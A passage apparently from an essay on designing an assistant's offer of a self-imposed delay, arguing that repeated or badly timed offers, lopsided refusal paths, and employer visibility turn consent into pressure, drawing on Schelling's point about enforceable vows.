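Repeating the offer would turn it into pressure. Suppose a user who doesn't want the wait still has a 10% chance of accepting each offer, because she is distracted or wants the message to go away. After ten offers, there is a 65% chance that she has accepted at least once. If the company treats a yes as permanent but keeps asking after every no, it can eventually get almost anyone to accept friction they don't want.

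A single offer can also pressure the user if it comes at the wrong time. If the assistant makes the offer while Maya is waiting for her cancellation to go through, she may think she has to accept before the cancellation will continue. The offer can also pressure her if she can accept with one click but has to open a settings page to refuse, or if the assistant asks more questions after she refuses. An accepted rule should expire, perhaps after three months, so that the user has to decide again to keep it.

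Other people can apply pressure too. Schelling thought the strongest objection to enforceable vows was that employers, courts and spouses might demand them once they were available. He gives the example of lie-detector tests, where people take a refusal to submit "voluntarily" as a sign of having something to hide. If Maya's employer could see whether she had accepted a day's wait before sending emails to clients, she might feel she had to accept it. Only Maya should therefore be able to see her answer, even on a company account.
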